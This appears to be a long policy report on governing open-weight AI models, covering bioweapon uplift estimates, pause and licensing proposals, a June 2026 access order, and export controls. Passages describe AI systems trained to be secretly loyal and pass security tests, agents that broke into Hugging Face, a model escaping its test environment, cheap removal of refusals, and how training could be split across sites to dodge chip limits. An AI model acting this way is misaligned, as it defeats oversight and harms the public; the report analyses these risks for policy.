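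*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. About four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

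The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects. Much laboratory skill is manual, as it was in machining bomb parts, and a beginner may not know what to ask.

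The models in that trial are now well over a year old, and much stronger ones exist, some with open weights. A similar trial with current models would be more informative than any number of written exams. Until someone publishes one, estimates of the risk from today's open-weight models will rest mostly on judgement.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

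"In expectation" means an average over possible outcomes, and in most years he would expect nothing like that number. He starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, and guesses that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". That gives

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000

The rest must come from a higher probability or from worse pandemics, and he stresses that the worst cases dominate. Suppose the extra risk is exactly 0.1% and one in ten of the resulting pandemics kills 700 million people instead of 30 million. The average is then 97,000 deaths a year, with 27,000 from the smaller pandemics and 70,000 from the larger ones.

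The most important unknown is how many people are willing and slightly able to attempt an attack. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that terrorists rarely try to maximise deaths, even though cheaper methods than disease already exist. Greenblatt agrees that there are few such people but thinks a handful of half-competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this low. He also fears that if one attack got enough attention, others might copy it, as has happened with mass shootings in America.

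Yet he thinks the benefits of publishing such models probably outweigh these deaths. His main worry is that people will later lose control of far more powerful AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how a model works inside and retrain it as they like, and they show the public what AI can do. If this reduces the risk of losing control even slightly, it saves more people than publishing the models would kill.

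The arithmetic depends almost entirely on the size of that danger. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and 100,000 deaths is one part in 16,000 of that, so a year of open weights would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by more than that fraction. If open weights instead raised the risk by the same fraction, for example by helping more groups to build dangerous systems, the conclusion would flip. Nobody can measure an effect that small in either direction. Greenblatt himself says that someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely should consider publishing a mistake, because he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits are that large.

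Another reader doubted the benefit to research, because safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt answered that this could change but conceded it was uncertain. If the reader is right, developers could keep the benefit with much less risk by publishing only small models. Greenblatt also says the benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

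He doesn't campaign for release, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he thinks a company that went ahead alone would be acting aggressively. He expects the harms of open weights to outweigh the benefits once models can speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. Until then, he would have developers remove virology from the training data, which he guesses could cut the risk to a half or a third. If the risk fell to a third, his figure of 100,000 deaths would drop to about 33,000.

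### Should governments wait for a small disaster?

Scott Alexander bets that small disasters will come before large ones and will frighten governments into acting. His argument is partly political. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that the public hates to prepare for a threat but loves to react to one, so people who push for a ban now would use up their influence and lose anyway. He thinks they should save that influence for dangers that give no warning, such as a takeover by an AI that hides its intentions. He also thinks hacking alone will get enough attention, even if no small biological attack comes first.

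For cybersecurity this is fairly convincing. Attacks are common, they usually do moderate damage, and societies recover. Lambert likewise expects the government to act only after measurable harm, and then to overreact. The events of 2026 are a partial test, and so far the reaction has been mild. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, the White House produced a voluntary framework for closed models, a reasonable focus since closed models had caused the break-in. The government might also get used to AI break-ins and treat the next one as normal.

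The argument is much weaker in biology. Alexander assumes that deaths will rise gradually as attackers get better help. Anthrax might work like that, because it doesn't spread from person to person. A contagious disease behaves differently. Epidemiologists write R for the number of people that each case infects on average. If R is below 1, an outbreak dies out, and each initial case leads on average to a total of

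1 ÷ (1 − R)

cases. With R at 0.5 that is 2 cases, and with R at 0.9 it is 10. Above 1, the outbreak can grow until immunity or countermeasures stop it. The attacker's ability may therefore improve gradually while the harm jumps from a cluster of cases that doctors barely notice to a pandemic. There may be no middling disaster to serve as a warning.

The models also improve in jumps. Within about two months, Z.ai's models went from never taking full control of a target program in Anthropic's tests to sometimes doing so. If biological ability jumped similarly, Alexander's interval between slightly helpful and very dangerous could be a single release.

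A ban also would not remove the model that had helped with the attack, which is why AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the risk from such releases "persistent and irreversible".

Alexander is probably right that a general ban has little chance before something goes wrong, but other measures don't require restricting models. Greenblatt thinks that properly checking DNA orders and the customers who place them could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs, though not from models that can help design new weapons. Governments could require these checks now, and the checks would protect people even if the small disaster Alexander describes never happened.

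## Would a pause or a licensing regime leave AI in the hands of a few?

DNA checks would leave AI itself unrestricted, but many people want governments to go further. Under a licensing regime, developers would need government permission to train or release models above some threshold. Under a pause regime, governments or companies would halt or slow the building of more capable models. Critics of both fear an oligarchy, in which a few companies and states control a technology that everyone else needs. That fear combines five mechanisms:

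1. Compliance costs. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year takes 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million.
2. A frozen ranking. If everyone stops building on the same day, whoever is ahead that day may stay ahead.
3. Dependent regulators. Officials get much of their information from the companies they license, and some of them will want jobs there later.
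4. A switch for the state. A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also threaten to block it for political ones.
5. No exit. People who can't hold the weights have to accept a supplier's terms or go without.

### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the worst outcome. People who want to overthrow a government normally need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of those soldiers or officials can refuse or warn somebody. The paper argues that AI able to do their jobs would remove this protection, even in an established democracy.

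"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to him, and these would pass the army's security tests, enter military use and then turn on the government. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop them.

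Nobody has attempted such a coup, and today's models can't replace an army. The argument is about systems more capable than people at most things. Exclusive access to such systems could come before robot soldiers, because a company whose models do much of its research may widen its lead over competitors. Suppose a company is six months ahead and AI doubles the speed of its research, while its nearest competitor continues at the old pace. After a year, its lead is 18 months of progress at the old pace.

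Both sides can use this argument. If a licensing regime allowed only two companies to train the strongest models, fewer people would have to join a plot. A race without rules could also end with one company far ahead. Davidson and colleagues suggest rules that bar models from helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent groups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. None of this requires publishing weights. Publishing a model would end exclusive access to it, but would also let a plotter train away its refusal to help.

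### What MIRI's treaty would permit

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades.

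The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

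A rough calculation shows how low these limits are. At half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would therefore reach the lower limit in

10^22 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

and the upper limit in about two years. At $2 an hour for each chip, roughly what Anthropic's testers paid when they removed GLM-5.3's refusals, a run at the lower limit costs about $5,600 and one at the upper limit about $560,000. A university could afford either. But the upper limit is only a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek used to train R1, according to the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, and a fifth of what OpenAI used for the larger version of gpt-oss.

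People could keep using existing AI, so the strongest models would stay, under inspection, with the companies that had trained them before the treaty, and no newcomer could legally build an equal. Open-weight models already released would remain useful. Kimi K3 has run on 16 H200 chips, which would be right at the limit for unmonitored chips if inspectors counted processing speed, because an H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for the model would have to be in a monitored facility.

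The United States and China would hold most of the power over the treaty. They would be the first members of its executive council. The council could admit others, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Most countries would be in a position similar to that of states without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They suggest limiting this risk with multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would allow time to set up institutions that could govern it, and world leaders could require progress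 on the problem of concentrated power before ending the halt.

This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. MIRI doubts that anybody could, and if nobody can, the treaty's purpose is to prevent extinction rather than oligarchy. Someone who thinks superintelligence is many decades away would instead compare the treaty with today's market, which has several competing American developers and Chinese ones that publish weights. By that comparison, the treaty would leave power in fewer hands.

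### What Amodei's proposal would permit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies in September to slow down without stopping, because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do with more ability. He thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

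His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

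"Pacing the frontier" can cover many different rules. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes it from a pause, defining it as adjusting the speed of AI development to how well society is coping, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. Amodei became more specific at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and measures to pace the frontier.

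The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the first of two newsletter articles about the essay. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. In the second article, Parekh reports that an agency could block a release or an internal training run if a model's abilities had outgrown its safety and security measures, a power he calls "close to a license to train".

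The strongest models would stay with the companies that lead now, but evaluators and officials could inspect them. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and acknowledged that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to suit the companies being regulated. According to Parekh, he wants a defined process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

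Amodei argues in the November essay that a responsible company can pull its competitors towards better practice, and that this "works better if you are the leading company". He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. But his argument gives critics who distrust Anthropic another reason for concern, because it implies that the company's own lead is good for the world.

### Can licences exempt small developers?

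Exemptions are a good way to deal with compliance costs, and both proposals include one. MIRI's treaty would impose no requirements on anyone training a model with fewer than 10^22 operations, and Amodei's law would not apply to a start-up far behind the frontier.

Exempting smaller companies can create a new obstacle at the point where the exemption ends. If a $50 million cost applied to every company with revenue above $500 million, a company crossing that threshold would go from paying nothing to paying a tenth of its revenue just as it became a serious competitor. A levy proportional to revenue could avoid this jump. At 1%, a company with $100 million in revenue would pay $1 million and one with $20 billion would pay $200 million. The regulator could use the money to do the testing itself.

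Neither arrangement would help a developer that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model, because its main obstacle would be the licence conditions, not the fee. If the agency required safeguards that survive fine-tuning, it would in effect reserve the most capable models for developers that keep their weights private.

### Would a halt keep the leaders ahead?

Supporters of a pause reply that it would also bind the leaders. How much this helps depends on where the limit is set. Suppose one company is six months ahead and a rule lets everyone build up to the leader's present level. A follower that keeps its pace will catch up in six months. But if the limit is below what the leader already has, the leader keeps its model and nobody else can build one as capable. MIRI's proposed treaty sets its limits that low, so it would preserve much of the current ranking.

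Amodei's thresholds would let a follower catch up if its safety and security were good enough. Delays that apply only to the leaders would narrow the gap. Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A six-week delay would cut a six-month lead over a competitor that didn't slow down to four and a half months. Amodei notes that six weeks is a lot when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

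Restricting the leading companies better addresses the fear of a coup. In the earlier example, one company's lead grew from six months to 18 because its AI was doing the research. A waiting period on that use would slow the growth, and a halt would stop it. In this respect, a race may concentrate power more than a pause would.

But the rule has to cover what companies do internally. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Parekh. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. After that, its researchers could use the model for capabilities research while the public waits. A pause in releases without a matching limit on internal use therefore widens the gap between the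 company and everyone else, even when the company has good reasons to pause.

### Regulators who depend on the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that the September plan would benefit Anthropic at each step.

Karpf's best argument is that embedded evaluators would lack the power of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compares them. The government requires banks to let supervisors work inside them and can punish banks severely, but an evaluator whom a company has invited has no such backing. Pay is also a problem, Karpf argues, because an evaluator will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic if staff with the same skills in the same office earn five times as much. He has seen the company advertise entry-level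 jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, he expects the money to come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Amodei's November essay answers Karpf's criticism about legal force by proposing to write the evaluators into law and give an agency the power to block training. But evaluators could still be tempted by better-paid jobs in the industry. Exempting small developers wouldn't help with this, since the regulator would spend nearly all its time with the few large companies still covered. Public funding, competitive salaries and a waiting period before an evaluator could join the industry would help more. Karpf's criticism applies more to OpenAI's position. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, published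 a call for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but Parekh notes that their call mentions no government role or enforcement.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down might also break antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Companies that could lawfully agree to slow down for safety might also find it easier to keep prices high or newcomers out. A government could avoid this by setting the limit itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) likewise thinks AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't write it.

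### The access order of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off people's access to AI. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order for agencies to screen selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told senior White House officials on 12 June about a way to get past those safeguards (a jailbreak).

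At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

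According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, though, and the government may have had stronger evidence that it left out of the letter.

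Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the government was lifting the controls on 1 July. The interruption was short, and Anthropic's older models had stayed available. Still, a company that had built its service on Fable had no warning and no way to keep it running.

The officials may have been sincerely worried about cyberattacks, and the Stimson Center doesn't claim to know their motives. It points out that the order followed a public clash between the government and Anthropic over the military use of its models, and that officials can also use a power meant for safety to discipline a company that has displeased them. It adds that foreign countries have now seen how Washington can withhold American AI, and may turn to Chinese models instead.

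Officials did all this without a licensing law, using export controls as they had against encryption software in the 1990s. A licensing law could therefore narrow the state's power if it replaced such orders with published standards, deadlines and a right to go to court. A badly written law would add to that power by giving officials a second way to block models while leaving export controls in place. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

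### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

Courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still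 stood in mid-November.

The dispute is evidence for two fears. One is that the state can punish a company that refuses it, which is the fourth mechanism. The other is that private companies can hold too much power. Anthropic could set conditions only because it controlled a model the Pentagon wanted, so a few private executives were deciding what an elected government could do with an important technology. Many people would approve of their two conditions and still worry about who will set future ones.

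With open weights, a customer could hold its own copy of a model. Anthropic would then lose its supposed ability to interfere with that model, and a company couldn't cut off the army or anyone else. It also couldn't stop the army from using the model for surveillance, a point Nathan Lambert raises in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation recorded as news of the designation broke. Citizens could use a published model to get around state control, but the state could download it too.

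### Open weights as an exit

Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball told Lambert that open weights are "the insurance policy". He expected people to depend on AI for much of their daily lives, and governments to want control of it for good and bad reasons. Foreign officials had already told him they feared an American president would switch off the public services of a country he was angry with. The June order, which came later, made that fear look reasonable.

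Companies can also limit what users get from a hosted model. According to the Stimson Center, the first release of Anthropic's Fable passed some requests that looked like distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling the users, although it notified users who triggered other safeguards. AI researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the change visible. Someone running published weights would not have had their requests rerouted in this way.

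The Stimson Center accepts that holding back Mythos at first may have been right, but warns against making such restrictions permanent. That would let a few companies and American agencies decide who may use AI and what answers they get. It also thinks restriction distracts governments from repairing weak systems, and notes that the administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, for 2027. Governments could restrict models and repair systems at the same time, but the proposed cut suggests that the US government may not.

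Being able to switch to an open model can be useful even if that model is some way behind the frontier. A hospital that loses access to a closed model but can switch to an open one six months older is set back six months instead of being left with no model. The supplier knows the hospital can switch, which limits the terms it can demand. Weights already published would provide this protection under almost any pause, if governments couldn't recall them. Under a licensing regime that blocked new open releases while closed models kept improving, the same weights would become a worse substitute every year.

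Someone also has to pay for the next open model. Lambert says that training costs are rising beyond what companies will spend on a model they give away, and that research institutes with about $100 million can train only decent models. Ball suggests that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could pay. Both expected closed American models to pull further ahead over the next few years. That hasn't happened yet, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, released after their conversation, kept the lag on cyber tests to months. But Americans who use those models as an alternative to closed ones depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish them.

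In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold expects this to slow the race as well, probably because a company has less to gain from an expensive model if competitors can sell access to it on the first day. Customers could always run the model without the company, but every dangerous ability in a public model would spread at once. The rule would exempt internal and research models, so a company could avoid it by keeping its best model for its own use. A few insiders would then have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

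### Publishing weights does not share out the chips

Even if every developer published everything, some people could make far more use of it than others. Lambert says releasing a huge model almost doesn't matter to someone who lacks the hardware and expertise to turn it into a working system. He guesses that running one might take 80 servers of H100 chips and $100,000 a day. K3 turned out to run on two servers, so using a strong model can cost far less than he feared, though using it on a large scale would cost more.

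Suppose a hospital runs K3 on 16 chips, enough for 54 requests at once, while a cloud company assigns 100,000 similar chips to the same model. The cloud company can run

(100,000 ÷ 16) × 54 = 337,500

requests at once. Both have the same weights and equally capable agents, but the cloud company has 6,250 times as many. It could search far more software for flaws, run more experiments towards the next model, or try more approaches to a problem and keep the best. Large installations also tend to use their chips more efficiently, so the real difference would probably be bigger.

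This inequality makes little difference to a person who needs one good assistant, but it greatly affects who can gain the kind of power Davidson and colleagues describe, which comes from directing a huge workforce of AI systems. Publishing weights ends a developer's monopoly on a model but leaves the owners of data centres with most of the capacity to use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the largest cloud businesses, all signed the industry's letter in favour of open weights.

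Unequal access to compute is therefore a reason to doubt that open release would spread power evenly. It does not make licensing any safer, because the same companies might then own both the data centres and the only permitted models. Open weights at least separate control of the models from ownership of the data centres, so a customer can move a model from one host to another.

They don't remove the state's power to cut off access, however. Ball observes that a government can regulate any commercial relationship, and renting chips is one. An order like the one sent to Anthropic wouldn't reach a business that runs K3 on rented machines, but the government could send the next order to the company that owns the machines.

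## Can governments still restrict the spread of weights?

A government can act at six points in a model's life. It can control the chips, the training run and the release, and afterwards it can act against the sites that host the weights, the businesses that use the model and the individuals who keep a copy. Action after release looks unpromising. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods. But Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

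### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and officials control them much as they control other goods, with licences, customs checks and penalties for sellers. But a Chinese developer could avoid these controls without smuggling by renting chips in another country.

The Commerce Department closed part of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. Anyone selling advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and the rule also covers firms from Macau and from other countries under an American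 arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If each H100 does 10^15 operations a second, 760 of them do 7.6 × 10^17. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a Chinese firm just under the limit could repeat that run in

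4 × 10^24 ÷ (7.6 × 10^17) ≈ 5.3 million seconds, or about two months

A run of 10^26 operations would take the same chips more than four years. The limit therefore allows a good deal of useful work but rules out the largest training runs at a single site.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Commerce Department fears that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

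Lawyers disagree about whether using a machine remotely counts as an export. After the June order against Anthropic, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised the question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. The November rule largely avoids this problem because the licence applies to the chip, not the rental.

The restriction still depends on what the seller knows. American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid liability by ignoring warning signs. But a Chinese laboratory could rent computing power through a company in a third country, and the seller might not know. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists other gaps in the controls, including algorithms that need fewer chips and a grey market growing faster than the agencies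 meant to contain it. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that the controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead.

A delay in training also delays the next open-weight release, which may be worth having. It does nothing about the weights people already have.

### Training

None of the three governments requires a developer to get permission before training a large model. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations.

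A threshold is easiest to enforce when thousands of chips run for months in one building whose owner knows the customer. Someone could hide a training run more easily by splitting it among many sites.

Splitting up a training run is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. Groups of chips work on different stretches of text, so each group calculates a different change to the weights. The groups normally average those changes after every step. For a model the size of Kimi K3, one full set of changes at two bytes per weight is 5.6 terabytes, which takes about 75 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If a step took ten seconds, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

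In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that avoids much of this problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before combining its changes with those from the other sites. If each step takes ten seconds, a site trains for 83 minutes between exchanges. Compressing the changes to a quarter of their size cuts the transfer to about 19 minutes, and the chips can do some of their work during the transfer.

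People have used methods of this kind on real models, though much smaller ones. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. In March 2026 the team behind Covenant-72B reported what it called the largest run of its kind, in which volunteers anywhere could join over the internet. The model has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was

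6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

That is about an eighth of the compute used to train R1 and one two-hundredth of 10^26. Large companies have split much bigger runs between their own data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini models. But they use fast private networks, and a regulator knows which company to ask.

Suppose a Chinese developer wanted to complete 10^26 operations in six months while keeping every site under the American limit. One site with 760 H100s could do about 1.2 × 10^25 in that time, so the developer would need eight or nine sites, plus some more to cover losses. Each site would have to hold a complete copy of the model and the working numbers for training it. For a model of K3's size, these would take up around 45 terabytes, which would fit in the roughly 61 terabytes of memory on 760 H100s.

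The Commerce Department anticipated part of this. Its rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One cloud company's sites could easily fit that description, but it is much less clear that nine data centres with nine owners would, when each owner sees an ordinary customer uploading a large file every hour or two.

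This gap is real but so far mostly theoretical. Nobody has publicly trained a model anywhere near K3's size this way, and investigators could notice any one of the nine rental contracts signed under false names. Post-training is a more practical worry, because when a model practises tasks that a computer can mark, many machines can make attempts separately and need only occasional updates to the weights. Prime Intellect did this across scattered machines with a 32-billion-weight model in 2025. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's attack skills through post-training alone, so a rule aimed at huge clusters could miss the stage that matters most for cyberattacks.

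### Release in the United States

American policy on publishing weights has moved from caution to encouragement, with one attempt at regulation in between. In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It wanted officials to collect evidence, decide in advance what would count as a serious risk, and be ready to act.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies would have needed permission to send such weights to a broad set of countries, although firms from the United States and certain allies were exempt for most destinations. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology.

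It exempted every open-weight model and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so each strong open release would have removed more closed models from control. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this for leaving most open development outside the system while the US government spent years trying to slow China by restricting chips. The exemption was at least realistic, because a licence to export a file makes little sense when anyone can download it.

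The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 chip rule formally deleted most of it, including the category for model weights. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* encouraged developers to publish weights. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios wrote that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He presented the administration's position as the opposite to this.

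The officials who wanted action against Kimi K3 in 2026 have not changed the law. The voluntary testing framework of August left out open-weight models, and an article in Tech Policy Press objected to the omission. The article conceded that some of the most disturbing incidents involved closed models, but it cited cybersecurity researchers who said K3 had also escaped from a test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

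As of December 2026, an American developer can therefore publish the weights of any model without government permission. The Commerce Department could still try to stop a particular release by sending the developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, in which it told the company that specific exports needed a licence. The letter would have to arrive before the release, because American export rules generally don't apply to published software and technology. The developer could then challenge it as a restriction on speech.

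### Release in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of the three systems that imposes safety duties on a published model itself. It exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish the weights and a description of the model's architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model, and foreign developers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. All of these developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

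The exemption has two limits, one of which concerns the licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict who may use a model commercially. K3 would probably not qualify, because Moonshot requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement.

The other limit is "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Above that line, the developer of an open-weight model has the same duties as the developer of a closed one. It must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so it would cross the line after

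10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Leading open-weight models were already training on about that many in 2025, so K3 is probably above it.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models, order developers to withdraw them from the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious threat to companies with European customers, but they have little force against a developer that earns nothing in Europe. A withdrawal order also cannot remove the copies that Europeans have already downloaded.

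The rules also leave a gap for altered copies. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only after using about a third as much compute as the original training. Anthropic's testers spent around $4,400 to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which would buy far less compute than that. Whoever publishes the altered copy would therefore probably have none of the duties that the Act places on Z.ai.

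### Release in China

Chinese leaders have praised open models for years while insisting on control. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against taking that line alone, because Xi went on to discuss risk and keeping AI controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank.

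On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published draft export controls that cover 23 AI technologies. Rong Zhihui (2026), writing in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, gives the thresholds for large models. A model's core technology would need an export licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. training took at least 10^26 operations
2. it has at least 2 trillion weights
3. it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

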